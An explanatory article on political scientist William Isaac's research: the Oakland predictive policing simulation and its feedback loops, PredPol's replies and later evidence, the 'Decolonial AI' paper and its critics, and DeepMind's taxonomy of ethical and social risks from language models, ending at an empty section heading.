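# William Isaac on sociotechnical AI risk and decolonial AI

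## William Isaac's background and the predictive policing simulation

William Isaac is a political scientist and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. He studies how AI systems cause harm through the institutions and people around them. He holds a master's degree in public policy from George Mason University and a doctorate in political science from Michigan State University. As a doctoral student, he became a research consultant for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit whose statisticians have worked for truth commissions and international criminal tribunals. He also held an Open Society Foundations fellowship before moving to DeepMind. When HRDAG (2021) named him to its advisory board, he was a senior research scientist on DeepMind's Ethics and Society team. He served on the board until 2025, according to HRDAG. The Simons Foundation's *William Isaac, Ph.D*, written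 during that period, lists him as a staff research scientist.

Isaac's approach is sociotechnical, meaning he treats a technology and the people, institutions and incentives around it as one system whose harms arise from how its parts interact. For example, any harm from a crime forecast depends on where officers go in response, what their superiors reward and which incidents they record.

Two research communities study the harms of AI. AI ethics grew from concern about bias, power and present harms, and AI safety from concern about misaligned or uncontrollable advanced AI. They were already divided in 2017, when Isaac's colleague Iason Gabriel joined DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. Isaac's later joint work, including the 2020 paper "Decolonial AI" and a three-layer framework for evaluating AI systems, draws on both. His first widely cited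 study, on policing, came before this work.

### Oakland's drug records

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police can be directed accordingly. In October 2016, Isaac and Kristian Lum, then HRDAG's lead statistician, published *To predict and serve?* in the magazine *Significance*. The paper starts from an old problem in criminology, which is that police records omit every offence that nobody reports and no officer sees. These omissions follow a pattern, because officers log more offences where they patrol more, and residents who distrust the police call them less. Lum and Isaac did not know how the two effects balance, but they described a model that learns from such records as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

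To test this on a real city, they needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. For most offences, no such estimate exists at the neighbourhood level. Drug use is an exception because public health surveys ask about it, so they combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, California.

A synthetic population is a list of artificial residents whose characteristics add up to the census totals. *A national synthetic populations dataset for the United States*, a paper on a later dataset of this kind, describes the usual method. The census publishes totals for each small area, such as how many households are in each income band and how many are of each size, but not for every combination of these characteristics, so statisticians start with a table of combinations from a sample of real, anonymous households. They scale the rows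 to match one set of totals, then the columns to match another, and repeat until both fit (iterative proportional fitting). They then draw households from the sample in the proportions of the fitted table and place them on the map. Lum and Isaac joined the survey to a synthetic population of this kind, which let them estimate the number of drug users in each small square of the city.

They treated this estimate as the truth for comparison, and gave three reasons for trusting it over the police data. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had used the survey as the more representative measure of drug use. The survey's designers aimed for a representative sample, whereas arrest records are a by-product of police work. And although some people lie about drugs in health surveys, they have far more reason to hide drug use from someone who can arrest them.

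The forecasts came from the algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software and one of the few to have published its method. PredPol's founders adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. For each square $n$ of a city, the predicted rate of crime at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate, and each past incident, at time $t_i$, raises the rate by $\theta\omega$, an increase that decays at speed $\omega$. The formula doesn't account for who lives in the square or how many officers were there when the incidents were recorded. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols.

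In the police records for 2010, drug arrests were mainly around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. In the survey-based estimates, drug use occurred across the whole city, roughly in line with population density, and at similar rates for each racial group. PredPol's algorithm followed the pattern in the police records. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of the targeted policing.

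As designed, the algorithm copied the geographic pattern in the records, and this involved no feedback loop.

### Bounded and runaway feedback

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the data it later learns from, so an initial error can persist or grow. Lum and Isaac added one in a second simulation. They raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police on a given day of 2011, assuming that officers who spend more time in a place find more crime there. They then used the enlarged records in the next day's forecast. Over the year, the predicted crime rate in targeted squares moved further above the rate elsewhere than it did in a run without the extra crimes.

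Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose two districts have equal true crime, but the police record 12 incidents a day in the first and 10 in the second, and the forecast is the average of the last ten days of records. The forecast ratio starts at 1.2. If the software flags only the first district, records there rise by 20%, to 14.4 a day. After five days the average is 13.2 and the ratio is 1.32. After ten days the ratio is 1.44, so the error has more than doubled. The ratio then stays at 1.44, because the 20% always applies to the same 12 underlying incidents and the second district keeps recording 10.

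PredPol's real algorithm is more complicated than an average, so its ceiling may be different, but the illustration is still a reason to be wary of the stronger descriptions of the study. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported that the algorithm became "orders of magnitude" more confident, while Lum and Isaac wrote only that it became "increasingly confident".

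Feedback without a ceiling requires a different assumption, that an area the police do not visit adds nothing to the crime data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) identified this assumption in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls represents the crime data. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, a ball of that area's colour goes into the urn. The officer finds crime at exactly the true rate, so the model leaves out prejudice.

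Let $x$ be the share of A's balls in the urn. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the true crime rates. Whenever $\lambda_A$ is smaller than $\lambda_B$, this is less than $x$, so A's share keeps drifting down. With rates of 10% and 11%, the officer ends up spending all of the time in B. With equal rates the long-run split is random, and the starting balls fix its odds, so the system never learns that the two areas are alike.

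Real police data also include calls from residents, which arrive whether or not an officer is near. Ensign and colleagues proved that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it, and their formula can be used to calculate how much. With rates of 10% and 11%, a fair split would give A 47.6% of patrols. If residents' reports carry half the weight in the data, A settles at 46.4%, close to the fair split. At a tenth of the weight it settles at 37.6%, and at zero weight it gets nothing. All of this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Lum and Isaac had given reasons to doubt. Ensign and colleagues also devised a correction to the incoming data that lets the software learn the true rates.

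So a great deal depends on how much of the record the police generate themselves. Drug possession, unlike burglary, has no victim to report it.

### PredPol's replies

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, defended the company in comments to Mic. He said it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, and instead used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft. Motherboard reported that PredPol also kept arrest data out of its algorithm.

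Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the article had used "arrests" for simplicity to describe crime reports, which included incidents that led to no arrest and so were close to the data PredPol uses. She added that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because an outside benchmark existed for it. Isaac returned to the subject of drug crime in his dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018). He cited emails, uncovered by journalists, in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the company's predictions for the San Francisco police. He also noted that a federal forecasting contest had asked entrants to predict drug crime.

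These answers show that forecasting drug crime was a real possibility, but not how large the bias would be for burglary. Lum argued that any model would reproduce the bias in any uncorrected police records. That claim about the mechanism is hard to dispute, but the Oakland figures measure only drug crime.

Critics also objected that the survey estimates place drug users at home, while people may use or sell drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that research finds most drug use happens indoors. The other incidents, about a third, could well involve dealing concentrated in a few streets, so some of the 200-fold gap may reflect where offences happened. The objection does not affect the feedback result, which does not depend on an estimate of true drug use.

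Isaac's statements to the press went somewhat beyond the data. He told Mic that such software is "basically used as a tool to validate police decisions". The simulation supports the idea that the forecasts repeat what police records already contain, but it provides no evidence about why departments buy the software or how they use it.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

The field evidence came from a randomized trial run by Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, two of PredPol's founders, who had a stake in the result. They had run it in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, had drawn the map, and the officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

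Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests by race over 510 test days of this trial. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime stayed level in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

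The trial provides good evidence on a narrow question. It compared software with analysts who worked for the same department, so it would show no difference if both sent officers to over-policed streets. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches. They also wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs shifted to arrests or discretionary crimes, which is the case Lum and Isaac had simulated. The design also could not reveal a slow feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within each division, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both.

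In his dissertation, Isaac reanalysed the trial's figures and came to the opposite conclusion. He objected that the researchers had counted all arrests, though the algorithm targeted only property crime, and that they had used raw counts even though the racial groups differ greatly in size. After converting the counts into arrests per 100,000 residents, he found that Black arrest rates in the boxes were 122% higher on algorithm days in the Southwest division and about three times as high in Foothill. He reported that the change was statistically significant for Black residents but not for Latino or white residents.

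The first objection is fair, but the reanalysis is weak. Dividing arrests by population doesn't alter each group's percentage change, since the same people live in the division on both kinds of day. It does change each group's weight in the significance test, which is meant for counts, but Isaac appears to have used rates. In Foothill, where Black residents are 3.4% of the population, a few arrests of Black people produce a high rate, which is then treated as a large sample. Isaac acknowledged other limits, including that the totals don't account for changes over time. He also compared arrests before and after PredPol's arrival and found increases in the neighbourhoods with the most reported crime, but without a control group he could not separate the software's effect from that of other changes in those years.

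The dissertation is more persuasive on why officers matter. Isaac argued that people tend to partly defer to a tool that seems expert, and that promoting officers for making arrests gives them a reason to make more in areas marked as dangerous. On this view, a "human in the loop" may amplify a biased forecast instead of correcting it.

### Predictions in 38 jurisdictions

Until 2021, nobody outside PredPol had analysed the predictions it gave its customers. That year the news organisation The Markup, working with Gizmodo, examined 5.9 million predictions for 38 US police agencies from 2018 to early 2021, which PredPol had left on an unsecured server. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of white residents. The typical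 correlation between predictions and race was low, at 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for white residents, but it varied widely between places.

These patrol recommendations came from the live product and are the same outcome that Lum and Isaac had simulated. They support the direction of the Oakland result, though mostly for crimes other than drugs. The Markup also cites a 2018 study of Indianapolis in which one of PredPol's founders had found, similarly, that the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The data also undercut the company's assurance about drug crime, since the software had made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald replied that agencies make their own decisions and that PredPol advises them against including such offences.

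The predictions alone don't show whether the targeting was wrong. MacDonald said that people in the targeted areas reported more crime, and The Markup could not check the forecasts against the crimes that followed. It also found little evidence that the predictions affected police behaviour. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2% of predictions, according to logs that may be incomplete. If officers ignore the predictions, the feedback loop in the 2016 simulation does not occur. Lum and Isaac were among the outside experts who reviewed a draft of The Markup's method, so its analysis is not wholly independent of theirs.

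### Oakland's decision and the later bans

Accounts of the 2016 study often misstate what happened in Oakland. The city's police did not implement PredPol in 2015, although the Eticas Foundation writes that they did. Motherboard interviewed Tim Birch, the official responsible, who had persuaded the mayor to earmark $150,000 for the software in January 2015 but withdrew the request that April. A senior colleague had convinced him that the software would damage public trust in the police more than it could help reduce crime. Mic confirmed in October 2016 that Oakland was not using it. Birch made his decision a year and a half before Lum and Isaac published, so their study cannot have caused it.

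In his dissertation, Isaac asked for independent audits, binding rules and a say for the communities affected, but not for a ban. He wrote that police departments need not give up analytics. Santa Cruz, one of PredPol's first customers, went further and banned predictive policing in June 2020. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC Aug 6 Meeting Packet* (2020) shows that a prohibition was on the agenda in Oakland that summer, and the city council adopted it in January 2021.

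Many other departments stopped using the software. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had dropped it, mostly saying that it was clumsy or gave them information they already had. Only one agency expressed concern about the racial disparities. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, a police technology company, took over parts of its business.

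Predictive policing continues, though the company no longer exists. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) covers what police should consider when they adopt forecasts about places or people. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, the kind that Lum and Isaac tested.

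## Decolonial AI: an argument from history and theory

The Oakland simulation traced a harm to one police force's records. Four years later, in *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) gave a much more general account of why AI tends to harm people whom older institutions had already mistreated. They argued that many such harms continue patterns of power that formed under colonial rule. Shakir Mohamed was Isaac's colleague at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png was a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute who had advised the United Nations on technology. They applied historical and social theory to cases that other researchers and journalists had documented, and ran no experiment of their own.

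### Values and power

The argument begins with the values that go into science. Researchers judge a theory by epistemic values, such as consistency and whether evidence could refute it. Moral and social values also legitimately matter, because they affect which projects researchers choose and how others use the results. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched Black men die of syphilis while withholding treatment. The Belmont Report of 1978 responded to such abuses with three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Mohamed and colleagues treat these principles as a minimum. Beneficence doesn't settle who defines a benefit, and the builders of an AI system usually have more say in that definition than the people it affects.

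One of their examples is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by expected medical costs. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it was biased against Black patients. Health systems had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so their predicted costs understated their needs. Nobody had to intend this result. The health systems wanted to save money, the developers chose to predict cost, and the patients had no part in either decision.

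### From colonial rule to coloniality

Under colonial rule, a foreign power seizes territory, exploits its labour and natural resources, and directly controls its social structures. Coloniality is the set of power patterns that formed under that rule and persist after it ends. The Peruvian scholar Aníbal Quijano located these patterns in political authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. A country can therefore govern itself and still have an economy, a language of education or a racial hierarchy that dates from the colonial period.

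Decolonisation can mean ending foreign rule (territorial) or undoing what that rule left behind (structural). Mohamed and colleagues are concerned with the structural kind. Scholars in decolonial theory disagree about what structural decolonisation requires. The Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o wanted to displace English as the unquestioned medium of teaching. Others would add neglected traditions to existing knowledge, or ask whose interests any science serves and whom it leaves out.

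"Decolonial AI" also borrows a distinction between metropoles, the centres of power, and peripheries, which have less power and contest the centre's authority. It suggests that large technology companies are now metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. It also warns that careless use of the distinction can reduce people's lives to a contrast between the West and everyone else.

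The practical purpose of this theory is foresight, which means trying to anticipate how present choices will affect the future. A historian identifies an arrangement that let a powerful group gain while others carried the risk. A developer can then check whether the same conditions hold for a planned system and, if they do, look for the same harm before release. British colonies, for instance, served as laboratories for new medical practices. A company that plans to trial software abroad could therefore ask whether it chose the country for its users or for its weak data protection law. Answering that requires evidence about the company, because the history is only a reason to ask.

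### Three forms of algorithmic coloniality

Mohamed and colleagues call the digital version of these patterns algorithmic coloniality, and they divide it into three forms:

- **Algorithmic oppression:** automated systems help to keep one social group subordinate and another privileged.
- **Algorithmic exploitation:** the companies and institutions around an algorithm take unfair advantage of people, who are often already marginalised.
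- **Algorithmic dispossession:** regulation and policy concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands at the majority's expense.

"Decolonial AI" treats algorithmic decision systems as its example of oppression and argues that they repeat a colonial pattern of racial hierarchy. It cites predictive policing (including the Oakland study), facial recognition that fails on Black faces, hate-speech filters that mark Black and queer vernacular as toxic, and national identity systems in India and Kenya. The evidence of bias is good for several of the American systems, which researchers had tested directly. The link to colonialism is less well supported, because the paper proposes it as a way to understand the bias and does not test it. The identity systems are a further difficulty for the argument because independent governments introduced them, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with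 the colonial past.

Exploitation covers data labelling, discussed below, and beta-testing, the trial of unfinished software on real users. Beta-testing follows a historical pattern of experiments on people with few protections, such as colonial subjects, enslaved women in the early years of gynaecology and the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study. The main modern example is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to "Decolonial AI", it tried out its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and intended to use them later in the US and UK. The paper calls this "ethics dumping", the export of harmful or unethical practices to places with less protection. That sequence fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted nine months after the 2016 US election. The paper also cites Palantir, a data analytics company that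 ran predictive policing tools in New Orleans without public approval.

"Decolonial AI" discusses national AI policy under dispossession, alleging that rich countries write rules that others then have to follow. A 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines found little representation of Africa, South and Central America, or Central Asia. At that year's G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they did not see their interests reflected in it. This is reasonable evidence of unequal influence, but the refusals also show that these governments, unlike colonies, could say no.

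The evidence is thinnest for international development, the other case of dispossession. Mohamed and colleagues see a risk that donors and companies will repeat colonial paternalism by deciding for poor communities what would help them. They draw on earlier critiques of technology projects in developing countries but do not examine a particular AI project in detail or compare projects that consulted residents with those that did not.

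Cases like these can show that a pattern exists somewhere, connect harms previously studied separately and suggest what to check in a new system, but they cannot show how common or how large the harms are. "Decolonial AI" selects examples that fit the pattern and does not count the systems that don't, so readers cannot calculate from it what share of AI systems in former colonies exploit people, or whether that share is higher than elsewhere.

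### The three tactics

The paper offers tactics rather than a complete solution, and readers have found them hard to apply. In *Decolonial AI*, a summary of a discussion of the paper among academics and data practitioners, Woodgate (2024) reported that some of the paper's language was "quite thick". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute asked for terms that developers could understand and concrete ways for marginalised groups to influence decisions.

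In a critical technical practice, a term from the AI researcher Philip Agre, developers question their own assumptions while they build, instead of leaving ethics to a review at the end. In the healthcare example, the team would ask before training whether cost is a fair measure of need, and could choose to predict something else. The paper applies the idea to fairness, safety, the diversity of teams, policy and the use of AI to expose discrimination. It describes causal definitions of fairness, on which Isaac had worked with Silvia Chiappa, as one way to bring social context into the mathematics.

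In reverse tutelage and reverse pedagogies, the powerful learn from the people their systems affect, as colonial powers sometimes learned from colonised peoples. A developer could document what a dataset leaves out, publish a model's known limits and pay affected people to help design and test it. In one example from the paper, users exposed faults in a system that scored comments for toxicity, and its developers documented improvements in later releases. A regulator could convene a citizens' jury before approving a system.

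Renewed affective and political communities replace benevolence from above with solidarity between developers and affected people. In Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*, Isaac pointed to Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation, as a group working toward a similar vision. A company could fund such groups without setting their agenda. A regulator could give people a right to contest a system's decisions, obtain redress and have a harmful system withdrawn.

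The paper treats AI safety as part of critical technical practice. Safety researchers say there is a specification problem when a system behaves differently from how its designers wanted. Mohamed and colleagues accept this as a problem, but they also ask whose wishes the specification contains, because a system could do exactly what its designers wanted and still harm people who had no say. They therefore want researchers to consider social and technical safety together. They also criticise the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017, for addressing autonomous weapons and advanced AI but not whose values were represented. The paper does not offer a procedure for settling conflicts between values. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) later took up the question of values, drawing on viśeṣa-dharma, a Hindu idea of duties that vary with the person and the circumstances.

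### Data labelling

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs in which they have marked the pedestrians. Mohamed and colleagues grant that this work brings economic development and flexible hours. But they argue that colonial history still affects labour law and its enforcement, that companies can now send work wherever inequality makes it cheap, and that this continues an older extraction of labour and knowledge. As evidence, they cite economic research on the lasting effects of colonial activity and the fact that many labellers live in former colonies.

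Recent surveys support their description of the work. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, surveyed 81 current and former data workers, mostly in Kenya. Of the 56 who disclosed their pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. (The paper's total of 42 leaves out the five lowest-paid.) Of the 62 who gave their hours, 38 worked more than eight a day. Of 63 respondents, 52 reported fear of reprisal for speaking up as a problem. These figures may be worse than typical, because a content moderators' union distributed the questionnaire and most respondents were out of work. Only 21 had done any labelling. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers labellers better. Of its 134 Kenyan data workers, 120 labelled data, and about half of the 134 worked 40 to 60 hours a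 week.

Where the workers live is weak evidence of a colonial cause. European nations at some point controlled almost every country, as Engadget notes, so a company that cared only about low wages would still hire mostly in former colonies. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, concluded from fieldwork on three continents that the AI supply chain follows the same outsourcing pattern as electronics and textiles. Companies keep the well-paid work in-house, buy the rest from outside suppliers and let those suppliers compete on price. This pattern explains low pay without reference to empire, and it fits the low wages and unpaid training that American data workers describe in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

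The colonial account better explains who works for whom. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) reports that France, which ruled Madagascar until 1960, is now the largest foreign client of its business services. The two countries still share a language and similar legal institutions. In one case, workers on the outskirts of Madagascar's capital watched footage from "smart" cameras in French shops that were supposed to detect shoplifters automatically. Three quarters of the island's data workers have degrees, yet few can advance, because French clients control the work themselves or give middle management jobs to contractors in French-speaking North Africa. Low wages alone would not explain this chain of command.

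Colonial history fits other cases less well. Venezuela had almost no trade in outsourced computing before its economic crisis of the mid-2010s, when many educated people turned to online platforms to earn hard currency. Its colonial history cannot explain that timing, because it was the same before and after the crisis. In Egypt, which Britain once occupied, Tubaro and colleagues found small firms that did data work for clients in China and the Gulf. Kenya falls in between. English, a legacy of British rule, makes its workers useful to foreign clients, but the most common employer in the survey by Pidoux and colleagues was Sama, a San Francisco company.

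None of these studies separates the two explanations, and Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that case studies are less suited to testing causes. A better test would compare the trade in data work between pairs of countries with a colonial tie and pairs without one, at similar wages. Even that would be hard to interpret, because a shared language is often a result of colonial rule, so holding language constant would remove part of the effect.

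For now, the colonial analysis plausibly explains some trade routes and who gets the better jobs, but it does little to explain why the pay is low. It also adds a moral consideration. If past injustice weakened a country's bargaining position, the local market wage partly reflects that injustice, so paying it may not be enough.

The tactics apply fairly directly to labelling. Developers could disclose how many labellers they use, where they work, what they earn and what instructions they receive, as Tubaro recommends. Regulators could apply due diligence laws like those in France and Germany, which make large companies responsible for labour rights along their supply chains. Some projects already come close to reverse tutelage. Union members helped Pidoux and colleagues write their questionnaire, and in the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Syria research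 their own workplaces. Most of these measures would also make sense on the ordinary account of outsourcing.

### Objections and replies

One general objection is to the word "decolonisation", which Tuck and Yang insist, in *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), means the return of Indigenous land and life. If a company can decolonise a dataset, the word loses that meaning, and the land stays with its present owners. Mohamed and colleagues can reply that they separate structural from territorial decolonisation, and that Quijano and Ngũgĩ had applied colonial analysis to knowledge and language well before 2012. This answers the charge of vagueness, but not the worry that easier projects will draw attention away from the question of land. Little in the tactics depends on the word, so a team could adopt all of them in the name of participation or accountability.

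The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes another general objection in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). According to African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?*, he would limit the term "decolonisation" to self-government in politics and economics because he thinks its wider use inflates the importance of the West and undermines African agency. He still holds that the negative judgement of colonialism is justified, a view Hull (2023) quotes in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*.

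Táíwò's objection implies that a colonial explanation of data labelling can hide the decisions Africans make themselves. Kenya's government has encouraged the outsourcing industry, and six of the 17 companies that Pidoux and colleagues mapped have their headquarters in Africa. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan labellers have formed the Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions. The objection has less force against reverse tutelage, which Mohamed and colleagues base on the activism of colonised peoples. People can also make their own decisions when their options are poor.

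Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, responds to the paper directly and finds a problem in reverse tutelage too. If the North "allows" the South to take part, the tactic may repeat an old story of Western generosity. Mollema would keep the tactic but extend it to every affected group, wherever they live. Mollema also considers the objection that data colonialism lacks the brutal physical violence of historical colonialism, and replies that AI helps governments identify and imprison people. That is a fair answer for surveillance but not for data labelling, where contract work is badly paid but very different from forced labour.

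Finally, two of the three authors worked for DeepMind, Google's sister company, which may have limited how far they could challenge corporate power. They state that the paper gives their personal views. If their employment affected the paper, it probably did so through their choice of examples and remedies. It does not make the argument wrong, and insiders may understand a company better than its critics do. The paper describes technology corporations in general as metropoles, but the companies it names for exploitative testing are Cambridge Analytica and Palantir. Png told Engadget that the authors were arguing for "a proper ceding of power". None of their tactics requires a company to give up power, and the practitioners in Woodgate's summary thought that real change would need some regulation from above.

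## Classifying the risks of language models

Mohamed and colleagues had wanted developers to look for harms before releasing a system. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind researchers tried to do this for language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) presents a taxonomy of 21 risks in six areas, grouped by type and cause. Isaac was one of the paper's 23 authors, along with ethics researchers such as Abeba Birhane and safety researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton.

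### Sources and scope

The authors gathered risks from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, and from news and civil society reports. They added others from their own experience, and DeepMind researchers held workshops to discuss harms that had not yet appeared. This method can identify many possible risks, but the results depend on who takes part. The authors acknowledged that the work came from within one organisation and that they still needed to involve affected communities, as "Decolonial AI" had recommended.

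They covered the harms of operating a language model but not those of building one, so the working conditions of data labellers are missing. They also excluded models that combine language with images or robotics, most risks that depend on a specific application, superintelligence, and any risk that seemed to need capabilities several years away. They did not weigh benefits, so the list alone is not enough to decide whether a model is worth releasing. The work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, and they called it a snapshot that would need updating.

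### The six areas

"Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models" labelled each risk "observed" if there was already good evidence of it and "anticipated" if it needed further study. Eleven were observed and ten anticipated.

| Area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
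| Information hazards | Leaks of private information | Correct guesses about private traits; exposure of other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad advice; encouragement of unethical or illegal acts | None |
| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
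| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes in an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploitation of users' trust |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental cost of operation; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

The first three areas have a common source in how a language model learns. The model estimates how probable each word is, given the words before it. The probability of a passage of $T$ words is then

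$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word in position $t$. Training adjusts the model so that passages in the training text become more probable. This objective does not separate fair text from prejudiced text, private from public, or true from false.

If the training text often links a group with something bad, a model that learns well will reproduce the link, which leads to discrimination. When other researchers tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. If a recruiter screens CVs with such a model, applicants may miss out on jobs because of the association. The way software picks words can make the problem worse. If a model gives "he" a probability of 70% after a mention of a doctor, and "she" 30%, software that always picks the most probable word will never write "she". Weidinger and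 colleagues counted this loss of minority usage as an exclusionary norm. Toxic language also comes from the training text, while poor performance often comes from a lack of it. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, but nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled datasets for it.

Information hazards involve true information. A model can memorise parts of its training text, and researchers who sampled GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, estimated that at least 0.1% of its outputs were word-for-word copies. Some contained personal details. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Developers can reduce such leaks by removing private data before training, but a model could still correctly guess a user's religion or sexual orientation from their writing, because it can learn the relevant patterns from other people's data. An employer or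 a government could then discriminate based on the guess. A future model might also work out a trade or military secret by combining many documents.

Language models would produce misinformation even if every sentence in their training text were true. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". This causes harm when somebody acts on a plausible falsehood, for instance by taking the wrong dose of a medicine or following advice to do something illegal. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it more. This is possible, but the better model makes one fiftieth of the errors, so people would have to act on its answers more than fifty times as often, or on much more important matters, for it to do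 more harm.

Malicious uses are those in which a person intends to cause harm. In the paper's example of email scams, sending millions of messages already costs almost nothing, and the main expense is the human scammer who has to take over when a victim replies. A model that can handle the first few exchanges would let the scammer find the most gullible people without spending time on the rest. Models could also save labour for propagandists who need hundreds of drafts to choose from, hackers who need code and censors who need to find dissent in a mass of messages.

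Human-computer interaction harms come from how people respond to conversation. People tend to treat a human-like chatbot socially even when they know it is a machine. They may then overestimate its competence and, for example, use it in place of a therapist. Because they do not fear its judgement, they may also tell it things they would hide from a person, which the company that runs it could exploit. Companies also build stereotypes into products, as when they give an obedient assistant a woman's name and voice.

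The last area covers effects on the economy and the environment. If a company automates the simpler part of customer service, the remaining staff may spend their days checking a model's output at a faster pace and with less freedom. The few well-paid new jobs would go to the people who develop the technology, so inequality could grow even if unemployment did not. Writers could lose income to a model that imitates their style without copying a protected passage. Each query also uses electricity, and people without a good internet connection get fewer of the benefits.

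### The 2022 version

*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), the conference paper that followed, is often the one people cite. It kept the six areas, renamed two of them and made the division between observed and anticipated risks much more prominent. Observed risks had separate passages on evidence and mitigation, while anticipated risks had their own subsections and shorter descriptions. The paper also called the taxonomy "comprehensive", whereas the 2021 version had called it a starting point.

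The paper gives the total as 21, but it has only 20 headings, ten for observed risks and ten for anticipated ones. It combines several earlier entries on private and sensitive information, merges unethical advice into material harm, and separates manipulation from the loss of privacy. It also moves unequal access from observed to anticipated and disinformation from anticipated to observed.

Disinformation was moved to the "observed" category on the evidence that human raters could not tell a model's fake news from articles by people, and that a student had used GPT-3 to write a convincing fake blog post. Neither was a real propaganda campaign, so "observed" here means that somebody had shown what a model could do, not that the public had been harmed.

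### Influence campaigns and AI companions

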